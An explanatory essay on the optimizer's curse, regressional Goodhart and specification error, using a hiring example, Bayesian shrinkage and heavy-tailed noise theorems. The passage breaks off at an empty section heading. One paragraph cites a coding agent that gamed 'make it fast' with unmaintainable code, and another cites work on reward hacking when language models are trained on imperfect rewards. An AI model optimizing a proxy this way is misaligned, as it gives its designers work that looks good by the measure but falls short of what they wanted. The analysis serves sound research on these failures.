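# The optimizer's curse, regressional Goodhart and specification error: three sources of disappointment under optimization

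## Three places where error can enter between a score and the value it stands for

When someone scores several options and picks the one with the highest score, it tends to turn out worse than its score. Decision analysts, economists and AI researchers have written about this under different names and with different errors in mind. The optimizer's curse comes from noise in the chooser's own estimates, while regressional Goodhart comes from noise in a measure that someone else gave the chooser to maximize. Specification error is a systematic fault in that measure, which makes it overrate certain kinds of option. The three often occur together but have different remedies.

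Suppose a firm has to hire one person. The owner wants somebody who will do the job well for years. She can't observe that in advance, so she tells a recruiter to hire whoever gets the highest official mark in a two-hour written exam. The official marks take a month to arrive and the recruiter has to make an offer sooner, so he skims each paper and estimates its mark. There are three applicants, and we assume, unrealistically, that job performance fits on the same 100-point scale as the exam. The figures are invented.

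| Applicant | Worth in the job | Luck on the day | Effect of coaching | Official mark | Recruiter's misreading | Estimated mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | +5 | +9 | 84 | +6 | 90 |
| B | 78 | −2 | 0 | 76 | +1 | 77 |
| C | 74 | +3 | +9 | 86 | −4 | 82 |

The recruiter hires A, whose estimated mark is 90 but whose worth in the job is 70. Six of the twenty extra points come from the recruiter's skimming. Five come from luck, because the questions happened to suit A. The other nine come from a coaching course for exams of this type, which raises marks without improving work in the job.

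If the recruiter had waited for the official marks, he would have hired C. If every applicant had also sat fifty versions of the exam, the luck would have averaged out, but C would still have won with 83, against 79 for A and 78 for B. B is the best of the three applicants but wins only if coaching also stops raising exam scores.

### True value, formal objective, estimate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend), uses three letters to distinguish these errors. V(a) is the true value of an option a, meaning what the designer actually cares about. T(a) is the formal objective, the measure the designer gives the agent to maximize, which many authors call the proxy. U(a) is the agent's current estimate of T(a). In the example, the owner is the designer and the recruiter is the agent, so V is worth in the job, T is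 the official mark and U is the recruiter's estimate of that mark. The agent could also be a committee or a computer program.

The gap between the agent's estimate and the true value then splits in two:

U(a) − V(a) = [U(a) − T(a)] + [T(a) − V(a)]

This holds because the right-hand side only subtracts T and adds it back. It is useful because it separates estimation noise, the first bracket, which shrinks as the agent learns more about T. The second bracket doesn't contain U, so nothing the agent learns about T can change it for any given option.

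The second bracket has two parts of its own. Let x stand for the features of an option that one could describe before seeing its score, such as whether an applicant took the coaching course. Then

T(a) − V(a) = S(x) + N(a)

where S(x) is the average gap among all options with features x, and N(a) is whatever remains for the individual option. S is the specification error and N is the proxy noise. N averages to zero within every group of options that share the same features, which is the exact sense in which it is unrelated to any of them. An owner who knew about the course could expect nine points too many from anyone who took it. Nothing she could have known about A would have told her that the questions would suit A.

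Whether an error belongs to S or N depends on what one counts as a feature. A bad night's sleep counts as luck until somebody notices that applicants on night shifts always do badly. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, draw a similar line for a metric with an extra cause unrelated to the goal. They treat the extra cause as more noise if it has the same distribution as the error that the metric's user had assumed, and put it in another category if it doesn't. Their test depends on the error's distribution, whereas the split into S and N depends on whether some feature predicts the error. A coaching effect that followed the expected bell curve would be noise on their test but specification error on the S/N split. The S/N split is more useful for choosing remedies, because a designer can act on an error that she can predict.

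In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Muehlhauser describes a "true" value as the expected value one would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. On that reading, V is still an expectation. If the new hire breaks a leg in the second week, the outcome falls short of V, but this is not one of the three errors, because the recruiter's choice could not have favoured or avoided an accident that had not yet happened.

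Much of the confusion in this area comes from authors who work with only two of the three quantities. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, compare estimates with true values and have no separate formal objective, so T and V coincide. (They also use V for the estimate, which confuses people who read both literatures.) Manheim and Garrabrant have a goal and a metric that their decision-maker reads directly, so U and T coincide. Each framework contains one bracket of the identity, and a reader who knows only one framework can easily mistake its error for the whole gap.

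### Some statistical vocabulary

An estimate is unbiased if its errors average out to zero over many repetitions. If the recruiter skimmed A's paper a thousand times, forgetting it each time, and his estimates averaged A's official mark of 84, they would be unbiased. This holds for each applicant before anyone looks at the ranking, but not for whoever comes top, because coming top is evidence of an upward error. *The Optimizer's and Winner's Curses*, a talk summary from the operations research society INFORMS, describes executives who blame project evaluators for optimism when products keep falling short of forecasts, although unbiased evaluations would lead to the same shortfalls when managers use them to choose projects.

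A prior is what one believes about an option before seeing its score. If the firm's earlier hires were mostly worth between 60 and 75, the owner has reason to doubt a 90. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the score, giving the score more weight the more accurate one believes it to be. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse applies this rule.

Errors are independent when knowing one doesn't help you predict the others. Random slips in skimming are roughly independent. If a generous marker adds five points to every paper, the errors share a component. That component makes the winner's estimate five points too high but doesn't change the ranking, because only differences between the options' errors can change which one wins.

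Selection pressure is how hard someone searches the options for a high score. Picking the top scorer from three thousand applicants applies much more of it than picking from three. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as a threshold c that an option's metric must reach for the decision-maker to admit it, with a higher c meaning more pressure. An automated search can apply a lot of pressure without listing any options, by repeatedly adjusting a design in whichever direction raises the score.

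### Disappointment and loss

Write a* for the option with the highest U, the one that the agent picks. At least three different quantities could measure how badly the choice went:

- the agent's disappointment, U(a*) − T(a*)
- the designer's disappointment, T(a*) − V(a*), if she takes the formal objective at face value
- the loss, which is the highest V among all the options minus V(a*)

With the figures above, the recruiter's disappointment is 6 and the owner's is 14. The loss is 8 because B would have been worth 78. If the owner had relied on the recruiter's 90 instead of the official mark, her disappointment would have been 20. Disappointment is negative when an option turns out better than predicted, but loss can't be negative.

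Disappointment occurs when an outcome falls short of its prediction, and loss occurs when someone chooses a worse option than they could have. Either can occur without the other. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, uses the example of decision trees, which are diagrams of choices that depend on earlier chance events. A planner picks the option that looks better at each branch and then uses the same estimates to value the whole tree, which makes the valuation too high. The individual choices may still be the best ones available on the evidence, so Gelman places the curse in the valuation rather than the decisions. That is true in his example, but when some estimates are much noisier than others, the noise can also lead to worse choices.

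In Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, the chooser is disappointed but loses nothing, because the three options are equally good. Each has a true value of zero, and each estimate carries independent noise with a standard deviation of one. *Optimizer's curse*, a short explainer that quotes the passage, reports that the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser is on average 0.85 too optimistic. If the true values are instead spaced one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* the paper. The chooser picks a worse option the other 27% of the time, so the average loss rises from zero even though disappointment falls. Anyone who judged the procedure by disappointment alone would think it had improved.

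Loss can also occur without disappointment, when the winner's score is accurate but a better option ranks lower because its score is too low.

The difference between the agent's disappointment and the designer's matters most when the agent is very well informed. Suppose the recruiter waits for the official marks, so that U equals T for every applicant. He predicts 86 for C, and C's official mark is 86. He will never be disappointed by this or any later hire, however badly the exam serves the owner. The owner's disappointment with C is 12 points, but the recruiter can't detect it by comparing his predictions with official marks, because the two always agree. Any agent that knows a wrong objective exactly will have a perfect forecasting record, so finding the fault requires evidence about V from outside the exam, such as how earlier hires got on.

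### Where the names come from

Goodhart's law takes its name from Charles Goodhart, a British economist. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for money supply growth to control inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of money whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year Goodhart remarked that a regularity of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a post on a central-banking blog that appears to be his own account, describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

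We would expect some of that breakdown from selection alone, since the measure with the best record had probably also been lucky. But Goodhart's law, as Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, concerns real regularities that depend on the institutions of the time, rather than spurious ones. Goodhart likewise stresses that people change their behaviour once they have a target to meet. The popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

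James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, coined "the optimizer's curse" in 2006. They took the idea of a "postdecision surprise", which is a disappointment when negative, from 1984 work by Harrison and March. They also cite earlier studies of the bias, including a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for investment projects and a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on competitive bidding. The 1971 paper is the source of the "winner's curse", the tendency of the highest bidder for something of uncertain value, such as an offshore oil lease, to be the one who overestimated it most. Gelman, with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, published an overlapping analysis in 2007. By Gelman's count, other papers have cited it three times.

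"Regressional Goodhart" is much more recent. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, proposed that a proxy can fail under optimization in at least four ways, and MIRI's *New paper* (2018) announced the longer treatment he wrote with David Manheim. In the regressional case, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. In the extremal case, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The causal case arises when the decision-maker's own intervention breaks the link, and the adversarial case when other agents with different goals exploit the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant say that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed, and the regressional one is perhaps the furthest from it, since it doesn't require anyone to change their behaviour. Specification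 error isn't one of the four. It overlaps most with the extremal case, but it also occurs at ordinary marks, as when an exam rewards coaching.

Yudkowsky combined Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse into "Goodhart's curse", in which an agent that powerfully optimizes a proxy tends to choose options where the proxy exceeds the true value, even without intending to. He distinguished the formal objective, T, from the agent's estimate of it, U, because better knowledge brings the estimate closer to the objective but doesn't correct any fault in the objective itself.

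People easily confuse the three errors because an agent that ranks options by U ranks them by the sum of true value, specification error, proxy noise and estimation noise, and any of the four can produce a high total. Among applicants who are equally good at the job, the one with the largest total error comes top, whatever that error consists of, and a longer list of applicants gives more chances for a large error. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that optimization amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. The amplification is the same whether the difference comes from luck or coaching. The owner can't tell from a winning estimate of 90 alone whether twenty of its points came from careless skimming or from a coaching course.

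## The optimizer's curse and its Bayesian correction

Suppose now that the owner wants only a high official mark from a new hire. The formal objective T then equals the true value V for every applicant, and the only error left is the recruiter's misreading of the papers. Smith and Winkler showed that the recruiter should still expect his pick to fall short of its estimate, which is the optimizer's curse. They proposed adjusting the estimates to remove this shortfall. Whether the adjustment also leads him to a better applicant depends on how the noise varies across applicants.

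### Why the highest of several unbiased estimates is too high

Smith and Winkler's first proposition assumes that every option's estimate is unbiased and that the chooser takes the option with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option's true value is then no higher than its estimate, and strictly lower if the chooser has any chance of picking an option that isn't the best.

Let b be the option with the highest true value. Errors in the estimates don't affect which option is b, so the estimate of b is right on average. The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate of b, because otherwise b would have won, so it averages at least the true value of b. The winner's true value can't exceed that of b, so the winning estimate is on average at least as high as the winner's true value. This proof doesn't require the noise to follow a bell curve, to be equally large for every option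 or to be independent between options.

In the notation used so far, with a* for the option the agent picks,

U(a*) − V(a*) = [U(a*) − V(b)] + [V(b) − V(a*)]

The left-hand side is the agent's disappointment, and the right-hand bracket is the loss. The other bracket averages zero or more, as just proved, so when estimates are unbiased, average disappointment is at least as large as average loss. A firm that records how far its chosen projects fell short of unbiased forecasts can therefore use the average shortfall as an upper bound on its average loss from choosing the wrong projects.

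A blog post, *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), applies the same reasoning to checkout lanes that turn out slower than the shopper expected and second dates that are less exciting than the first. The size of the effect depends on the number of options and how much their true values differ. When the options are equally good, the average disappointment rises from 0.85 standard deviations of the noise with three options to about two with thirty, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

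The original 2006 paper's numbers for options of unequal value are wrong. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants alerted Smith and Winkler, who traced the error to their simulation and published corrected results the following year. The table gives some of the corrected results for three options, with spacing and disappointment measured in standard deviations of the noise.

| Spacing between true values | Average disappointment, 2006 paper | Average disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
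|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 2.4 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Disappointment still falls as the options move apart, but much more slowly than the paper had claimed.

Smith and Winkler did not report the loss, but it can be roughly estimated from the table. At a spacing of 1.0, the chooser picks the wrong option 27% of the time and each mistake loses at least one unit, so the average loss is at least 0.27. It is at most 0.54, the average disappointment. The loss is at most 0.13 at a spacing of 2.4, and zero when the options are equally good. It is therefore greatest at intermediate spacings, where the options differ enough to matter but not enough for the chooser to tell them apart reliably.

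### Deriving the correction

Smith and Winkler recommend using a prior and Bayes' rule to adjust every estimate before choosing, rather than just lowering the winning estimate to allow for expected disappointment. They call the result "disciplined skepticism".

The normal case is the easiest to work out. Before seeing an estimate, the agent believes that an option's true value V follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and variance τ². The estimate U equals V plus normal noise that has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of V. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of each possible value v by the probability density of the observed estimate u given that value. The posterior density, which describes what the agent should believe after seeing u, is then proportional to

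exp[ −(v − m)²/2τ² − (u − v)²/2σ² ]

The exponent is quadratic in v, so the posterior is also a normal distribution, and its mean is the v that makes the exponent largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(v − m)/τ² = (u − v)/σ²

and solving for v gives the posterior mean:

m + α(u − m), where α = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

So the agent keeps only a fraction α of the distance between the estimate and the prior mean, where α is the share of the variance in estimates that comes from real differences between options. If official marks average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the recruiter's misreadings also have a standard deviation of 10, then α is one half and he should shrink an estimate of 90 to 75. If he reads perfectly, α is one and he should keep the estimate of 90.

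Smith and Winkler's second proposition is that an agent who picks the option with the highest posterior mean will not be disappointed on average. To see why, fix any particular set of estimates. That settles which option wins. The expected true value of that option, given those estimates, is its posterior mean, because that is what a posterior mean is. So the expected gap is zero for this set of estimates, and the same goes for every other set. (When T differs from V, the argument covers only the agent's disappointment and not the designer's.)

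The two propositions are compatible because they involve different averages. An unbiased estimate is right on average over the noise for a fixed true value, while a posterior mean is right on average over the possible true values given the estimates. The agent chooses after seeing the estimates, so the second average is the relevant one. Smith and Winkler call this "proper conditioning" in a passage that a commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* considers the crux of their paper.

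The formula doesn't contain the number of options, even though a longer list makes the curse worse. The recruiter should shrink a 90 to 75 whether it came top of three or top of three hundred. A longer list makes it more likely that somebody gets an estimate of 90, but the recruiter needs only the prior and the noise to interpret that estimate, provided he has got both right.

### A hundred options

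In this example, the true values of 100 options follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1. The agent's estimates add independent normal noise, also with variance 1, and T equals V throughout.

The estimates then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's estimate averages about 3.55. Since α is one half, the winner's true value averages half that, or about 1.77. An agent that takes its estimates at face value will therefore be disappointed by about 1.77 on average.

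If it halves every estimate, it predicts 1.77 for the winner on average and gets 1.77 on average. Individual predictions will still typically be off by about 0.7, but the errors average out over many choices.

But halving all hundred estimates doesn't change their order, so the agent picks the same option as before and gets the same true value. The best of the hundred options has an average true value of 2.51, so the agent loses about 0.74 on average with or without shrinkage.

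More accurate estimates would reduce the loss. If the agent averaged four independent estimates of every option, the noise variance would fall to a quarter and the average loss would fall by almost two-thirds. A larger pool of options would raise both the winner's true value and the loss. With 1,000 options, the winner's true value averages 2.29, about 0.95 less than the best option's.

### When some estimates are noisier than others

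Shrinkage left the order unchanged because every option had the same prior and the same amount of noise. Suppose instead that the recruiter reads applicant D's paper carefully but only glances at applicant E's. Marks again average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. He estimates D's mark at 75, with an error standard deviation of 5, and E's at 85, with an error standard deviation of 20.

For D, α = 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8, so the shrunken estimate is 72. For E, α = 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2, so the shrunken estimate is 65. He should hire D, who will score seven marks more than E on average, although E still has about one chance in four of being better.

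A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a larger example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on each box shows the number of coins inside plus the difference between two dice rolls. The first box holds 50 coins, and its label is exact because its "dice" have only one side. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but their labels use twenty-sided dice and range from 36 to 60. Someone who picks the box marked 60 therefore gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

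The labels gave the chooser a good clue to this. The nine noisy ones average 48.6 and have a variance of about 72, while two twenty-sided dice would produce a variance of 66.5 by themselves. That leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so α is about 0.07, and the 60 shrinks to about 49.4, below the 50 on the first box. The margin is narrow, and nine labels are not much to estimate a variance from, but the calculation needs no prior knowledge of how many coins such boxes usually hold. It only requires that the nine boxes belong to one population. Statisticians call this kind of model hierarchical because the options' values come from a distribution that the analyst also has to estimate.

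In both examples the chooser knows which estimates are noisy. If he doesn't, a very high estimate is evidence that the option belongs to the noisy group. Suppose true values have mean zero and variance 1, as before, but half the estimates have a noise variance of 0.25 and the other half a noise variance of 9. An estimate of 1.5 is slightly more likely to come from the low-noise group, and its posterior mean is 0.74. An estimate of 4 almost certainly comes from the noisy group, and its posterior mean is 0.43, so the chooser should prefer the option that scored 1.5.

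Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, studied this pattern in people's careers. They argue that the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability and that others should not imitate them. *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post on later work, describes Denrell and Liu's two models. In one, each success in a series of trials makes a simulated person's next success more likely. In the other, random noise affects performance directly. When either influence is strong, the most successful people are less skilled on average than those who did fairly well, because very skilled people are rare and moderately skilled people who had a lot of luck outnumber them at the top.

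Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol later compared the earnings of 49,000 Swedish men around the age of forty with their scores on a cognitive test from military service. Scores rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year (roughly €60,000), then levelled off and dipped slightly at the very top. The curve closely resembles those from Denrell and Liu's models. But the test doesn't measure motivation or social skills, which may well matter more at the top, and family connections could produce a similar plateau. I would therefore treat the Swedish data as consistent with the models rather than as a test of them.

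Extreme scores can also mislead when all options share the same heavy-tailed noise distribution. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates an industry of 50 firms. A firm's performance is its skill, either 0 or 1 with equal probability, plus luck that it draws on entry and keeps. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing tenth. When luck follows a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. When it follows a Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which produces extreme values far more often, the share rises at first and then falls back towards one half. In that case, a firm that has survived 100 periods is less likely to be skilled than one that has survived 20.

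Bayes' rule explains the reversal. With normally distributed luck of variance 1, a firm with a performance of 2 has an 82% chance of being skilled, and one with a performance of 10 is practically certain to be. With t-distributed luck, the chances are 71% at 2 and only 55% at 10, because luck produces such high scores so often that one point of skill barely changes the odds of reaching 10. The correct posterior mean therefore rises with the score and then falls, and an agent that used the normal formula would choose the wrong firm. When Denrell and colleagues let firms draw new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising under both distributions, because firms then survived by doing reasonably well many times rather than by being extraordinarily lucky once.

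### Does the agent's surprise matter?

Many people at first think the optimizer's curse is harmless, because if the agent would have picked the same option anyway, its surprise afterwards makes nobody worse off. One commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* expects the correction to usually leave the choice unchanged, as it does in the 100-option example.

The objection is correct if the agent must choose exactly one option, its estimates are equally reliable, and nobody uses the forecast for anything else. In practice, somebody usually uses the forecast for other things too. The same commenter points out, for example, that a person who expects the shortfall can budget for it.

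The forecast also affects the choice when the agent is free to do nothing. Suppose that adopting any of the 100 options costs 2.5. The winner's raw estimate averages 3.55, which suggests a profit of about 1. Its true value averages 1.77, so an agent that always adopted the winner would lose about 0.7 on average. An agent that halves its estimates will adopt the winner only when the raw estimate is above 5, which is the right rule. The agent knows exactly what doing nothing is worth, so this is another case of unequal noise, and a very common one.

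Decision trees raise the same issue, since the value of an early choice depends on the choices that follow it. In his July 2026 post *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman revisits his 2007 paper on trees with many two-way decisions. He and his co-authors tried two corrections in a simulation study, hierarchical Bayes, which Smith and Winkler had also used, and the parametric bootstrap. In the parametric bootstrap, an analyst fits a model to the data, generates artificial data sets from it and sees how far the usual estimate overshoots on those.

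Gelman regards Smith and Winkler's paper and his own as special cases of one general principle, since theirs deals with a choice among many options of differing uncertainty and his deals with many choices between two options. He says theirs is better, mainly because it makes a stronger case that the problem matters, and he regrets that the two teams didn't know of each other's work. Both arrived at hierarchical models independently, which is mildly reassuring.

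One reader of Gelman's post was confused because the curse seemed to violate the tower property, the rule that the average of an agent's conditional expectations equals its overall expectation. The property holds for posterior means, and the proof of the second proposition relies on it, but it doesn't apply to raw estimates because they are not conditional expectations.

### A guarantee inside the agent's own model

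The more serious objection concerns the prior. The second proposition holds for any prior, even an unreasonable one, because its average is taken under the agent's own beliefs about how true values are distributed. If those beliefs are wrong, the agent may be disappointed in practice even though its expected disappointment was zero.

In the 100-option example, suppose the agent thinks the variance of the true values is 4 when it is really 1. It then shrinks its estimates by a fifth instead of a half, and on average it predicts 2.84 for the winner and gets 1.77. If it thinks the variance is a quarter, it predicts 0.71 and still gets 1.77, which is better than it expected. Neither mistake changes which option it picks, because it still multiplies every estimate by the same number.

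A bad prior can do much more damage when the noise is unequal. People who compare charities by their expected impact have argued about this at length, and one of their examples uses twenty coins. Nineteen are fair and one comes up heads 70% of the time. An agent wants the coin with the highest long-run frequency of heads. It knows the 70% figure for the biased coin but doesn't know that the others are fair, and for each of them it treats every frequency between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It flips every coin twice.

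Under that prior, a coin that lands heads twice has a posterior mean of 3/4. This corrects the raw frequency of 100% substantially, but it is still above 70%. The agent therefore picks the biased coin only if none of the nineteen fair coins lands heads twice, which happens about 0.4% of the time. A random pick would find the biased coin 5% of the time. The agent follows Smith and Winkler's procedure exactly, but it expects 75% heads and gets 50%. With two flips per coin, the agent does worse than a random pick whenever there are more than eight coins.

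Defenders of the correction reply that the prior is wrong and should be replaced with a better one. Somebody who knew that the coins were fair would estimate each one's probability of heads at one half, whatever the flips showed, and would choose correctly. The critic knows something that the agent doesn't, and no method of reasoning can make up for missing information. I think this is right as a defence of Bayes' rule, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to choose. She can't tell from her own posterior that her prior is wrong, and critics can fairly say that in practice it nearly always is.

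How much that matters depends on whether the agent can learn the prior from the options themselves, as in the example of the boxes. Under her prior, about a third of the coins should show one head and one tail. If the coins are fair, about half should. With twenty coins, typical results would favour the hypothesis that they are fair by only about three to one. With two hundred, they would favour it by more than 100,000 to one. So a long list of options, which makes lucky results more likely, also provides evidence for a better prior, as long as the options are similar enough for her to learn about one from the others. More flips of each coin would also help.

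The Bayesian correction is much harder to apply when the options have little in common. A programme that distributes bed nets and a research project on a speculative future risk don't obviously come from the same population, and there may be no past projects like the second one to learn from. *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer titotal, led Gelman to return to the subject. It quotes a charity evaluator's view that rough estimates of expected value need adjusting with a Bayesian prior, but that people can rarely do so reasonably by explicit calculation.

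An agent can at least check how much its choice depends on the prior. If it had already seen nine heads and nine tails from each of the nineteen coins, it would estimate a 0.55 probability of heads for a coin with two further heads, well below the biased coin's 0.70. When two priors that both seem reasonable lead to different choices, the agent can't decide from the estimates alone, and it may be worth getting better ones.

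Some statistical methods don't need a prior. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) develops estimates for a winning option that are as likely to be too high as too low, given that this option won, along with confidence intervals that account for the selection. A new, independent estimate of the winner would also be free of the bias. These methods still require the analyst to know something about the noise. Because they take the winner as given, an agent can use them to learn that its chosen coin is probably worse than it looked, but not to decide which other coin to pick.

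## Regressional Goodhart: random noise in the designer's measure

The recruiter's misreadings no longer matter once the official marks arrive, but the marks still depend partly on luck. If he hires the candidate with the highest mark, the owner will tend to get someone who is good at the job and was also lucky on the day. This effect, called regressional Goodhart, requires only a measure that adds random noise to what the designer cares about, so it can occur even when nobody has taken a coaching course and the recruiter makes no mistakes.

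Manheim and Garrabrant define the effect as selecting for the difference between the proxy and the goal as well as for the goal itself. In their simple model, the metric equals the goal plus a normally distributed error. In the notation used so far,

T(a) = V(a) + N(a)

with no specification error or estimation noise. They allow the error to have a mean other than zero. That would inflate every score equally, so it would spoil the forecast but not the choice.

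Garrabrant's earlier post, *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, uses the special case in which V and the error are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1. The 100-option example uses the same figures, so only its labels need to change. The agent now knows every T exactly, so it predicts an average T of 3.55 for the winner, gets 3.55, and has no disappointment. The designer gets an average V of 1.77 and is disappointed by about 1.77. The loss is still 0.74 because the agent picks the same option as before.

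The agent has no use for shrinkage here, because its estimates of T contain no noise. The designer can use the shrinkage formula to forecast V, but she needs the variance of N, which she can't learn from the agent's interactions with T.

The post also covers proxies that only correlate with the goal, where subtracting one from the other would make no sense. Someone who picks the option with the highest proxy score out of a million will on average get less true value than from an option whose true value is one in a million.

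### One error or two?

Garrabrant counts the optimizer's curse as an instance of regressional Goodhart, along with the winner's curse and regression to the mean. He is right mathematically, because in each case someone ranks options by true value plus independent noise, and the winner's noise is positive on average. If the owner had skimmed the papers herself, she would not need to separate the effect of her skimming from the effect of lucky questions to forecast from an inflated mark. She would add the two variances and use the total to shrink the mark.

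Separating them is useful in practice. The recruiter can measure the noise in his own estimates by marking the same paper twice, and he can reduce it by reading more carefully. But no amount of re-marking will show him whether the questions happened to suit the applicant. For that he needs evidence from outside this exam, such as a second exam with different questions. He can't even tell from the list of official marks how much of their variation is luck, since a variance of 2 across applicants could be half ability and half luck, or all ability.

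Suppose that half of the noise variance in the 100-option example belongs to the agent's estimates and half to the measure. The winner's estimate still averages 3.55, but its score on T averages 2.66 and its true value 1.77, so the agent and the designer are each disappointed by 0.89. If the agent then learns T perfectly, it picks a winner with an average T of 3.07, exactly as it predicted, and an average V of 2.05. The agent is no longer disappointed, and the designer gains 0.27 in true value. But her disappointment, T minus V, rises to 1.02, because the agent now selects more precisely for everything in T, including the noise. The true value of the best option is still 0.46 higher on average than that of the option she gets, and learning more about T cannot reduce this gap.

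The agent's incentives differ too. An agent that wants a high T has a reason to correct its own estimation noise, because that noise makes it do worse, but noise in T itself does not harm it.

Merging the two errors is therefore harmless when the same person sets and reads the measure and only wants a forecast, but it is a mistake when someone has to decide what data to collect or whose forecasts to check.

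*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses "regressional" more loosely than either side of this dispute, applying it whenever a proxy correlates with the true objective in training and the correlation weakens under optimization. In its example, a coding agent told to "make it fast" writes code that is fast but unmaintainable. On the definitions used here, this is specification error, because speed leaves out maintainability and a reviewer who looked at the code could predict which programs the measure would overrate.

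### Choosing the highest score and discounting it

When proxy noise is the only problem, Garrabrant advises choosing the option with the highest score. That score will be too high, but options with lower scores are worse on average. A designer who knows how the measure relates to the goal can calculate the expected V for that score. If she has a second measure whose error is independent of the first's, she can use the first to choose an option and the second to estimate its V. Machine learning researchers do the same when they hold out test data.

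In the 100-option example, the winner's average score on a second measure with the same amount of noise would be 1.77, which matches its average true value. The designer wouldn't need to know the prior or the noise variance to get this estimate, although a single reading would typically be off by about 1. She could instead use the second measure to choose better. If she scored every option on both measures and picked the highest average, the winner's average true value would rise from 1.77 to 2.05, but she would have no unused measure left and would need the formula for her forecast.

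Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of his four effects. This seems fair when the noise is normally distributed, since selecting harder still increases true value, though by less than it increases the scores, but other kinds of noise can behave quite differently.

### Selection with heavy-tailed noise

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is mainly about training language models on imperfect rewards, but two of its theorems concern the plain threshold model. In this model, the noise is independent of V, and an agent picks at random among the options that score at least t. The theorems describe the average V of those options as t rises without limit.

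The answer depends on how quickly large amounts of noise become improbable. With normal noise of variance 1, the chance of exceeding 3 is about 6% of the chance of exceeding 2, and the chance of exceeding 6 is only 0.3% of the chance of exceeding 5. Each extra point of luck is harder to come by than the last, so an option that clears a very high threshold has probably had help from a high V. Theorem 6 in the paper states this generally. If

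P(N > t + 1) / P(N > t) → 0

and V has a finite mean and no upper limit, then the average V of the accepted options grows without limit.

This condition is stricter than light-tailedness. Exponential noise is light-tailed, but its ratio doesn't approach zero. If the noise has a mean of 1, its chance of exceeding any level from 1 upwards is 37% of its chance of exceeding the level one point lower. If V is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average V of the accepted options then levels off at 1 as the threshold rises.

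With heavy-tailed noise the ratio approaches one. If the chance of exceeding t is proportional to 1/t², the chance of exceeding 101 is 98% of the chance of exceeding 100. One more point of luck is then almost free, so one more point of V barely improves an option's chance of acceptance. Theorem 5 shows that the average V of the accepted options falls back to the average V of all options, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. It has three conditions:

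- V has a finite mean.
- N is subexponential. This means that the sum of two independent draws is about twice as likely as a single draw to exceed a very high level, because one huge draw is enough and there are two chances of getting it. Power-law and lognormal noise both qualify.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than N, so that t^p · P(V > t) / P(N > t) → 0 for some p greater than 1.

The proof divides the accepted options according to their V. Most have an ordinary V, and the tail of the noise is so flat across that range that options with a higher V are hardly more likely to be accepted. Options with a very low V are rare to begin with and need even more noise to reach the threshold. A fairly high V combined with fairly high noise is also rare, since an option is much more likely to reach the threshold through one huge draw of noise. Some options could reach it on V alone, but V's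 tail is too light for them to matter.

By the same theorem with V and N swapped, if V has the heavy tail and the noise is normal, the average noise of the accepted options returns to zero at very high thresholds. Extreme scores then nearly always belong to extremely good options, so the designer's disappointment fades. This qualifies Manheim and Garrabrant's claim that regressional Goodhart "cannot be avoided" and that an inexact metric must diverge from the goal in the tail. The metric must diverge under their normal model if V is also normal, but not for every combination of goal and noise.

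### Weak and strong forms

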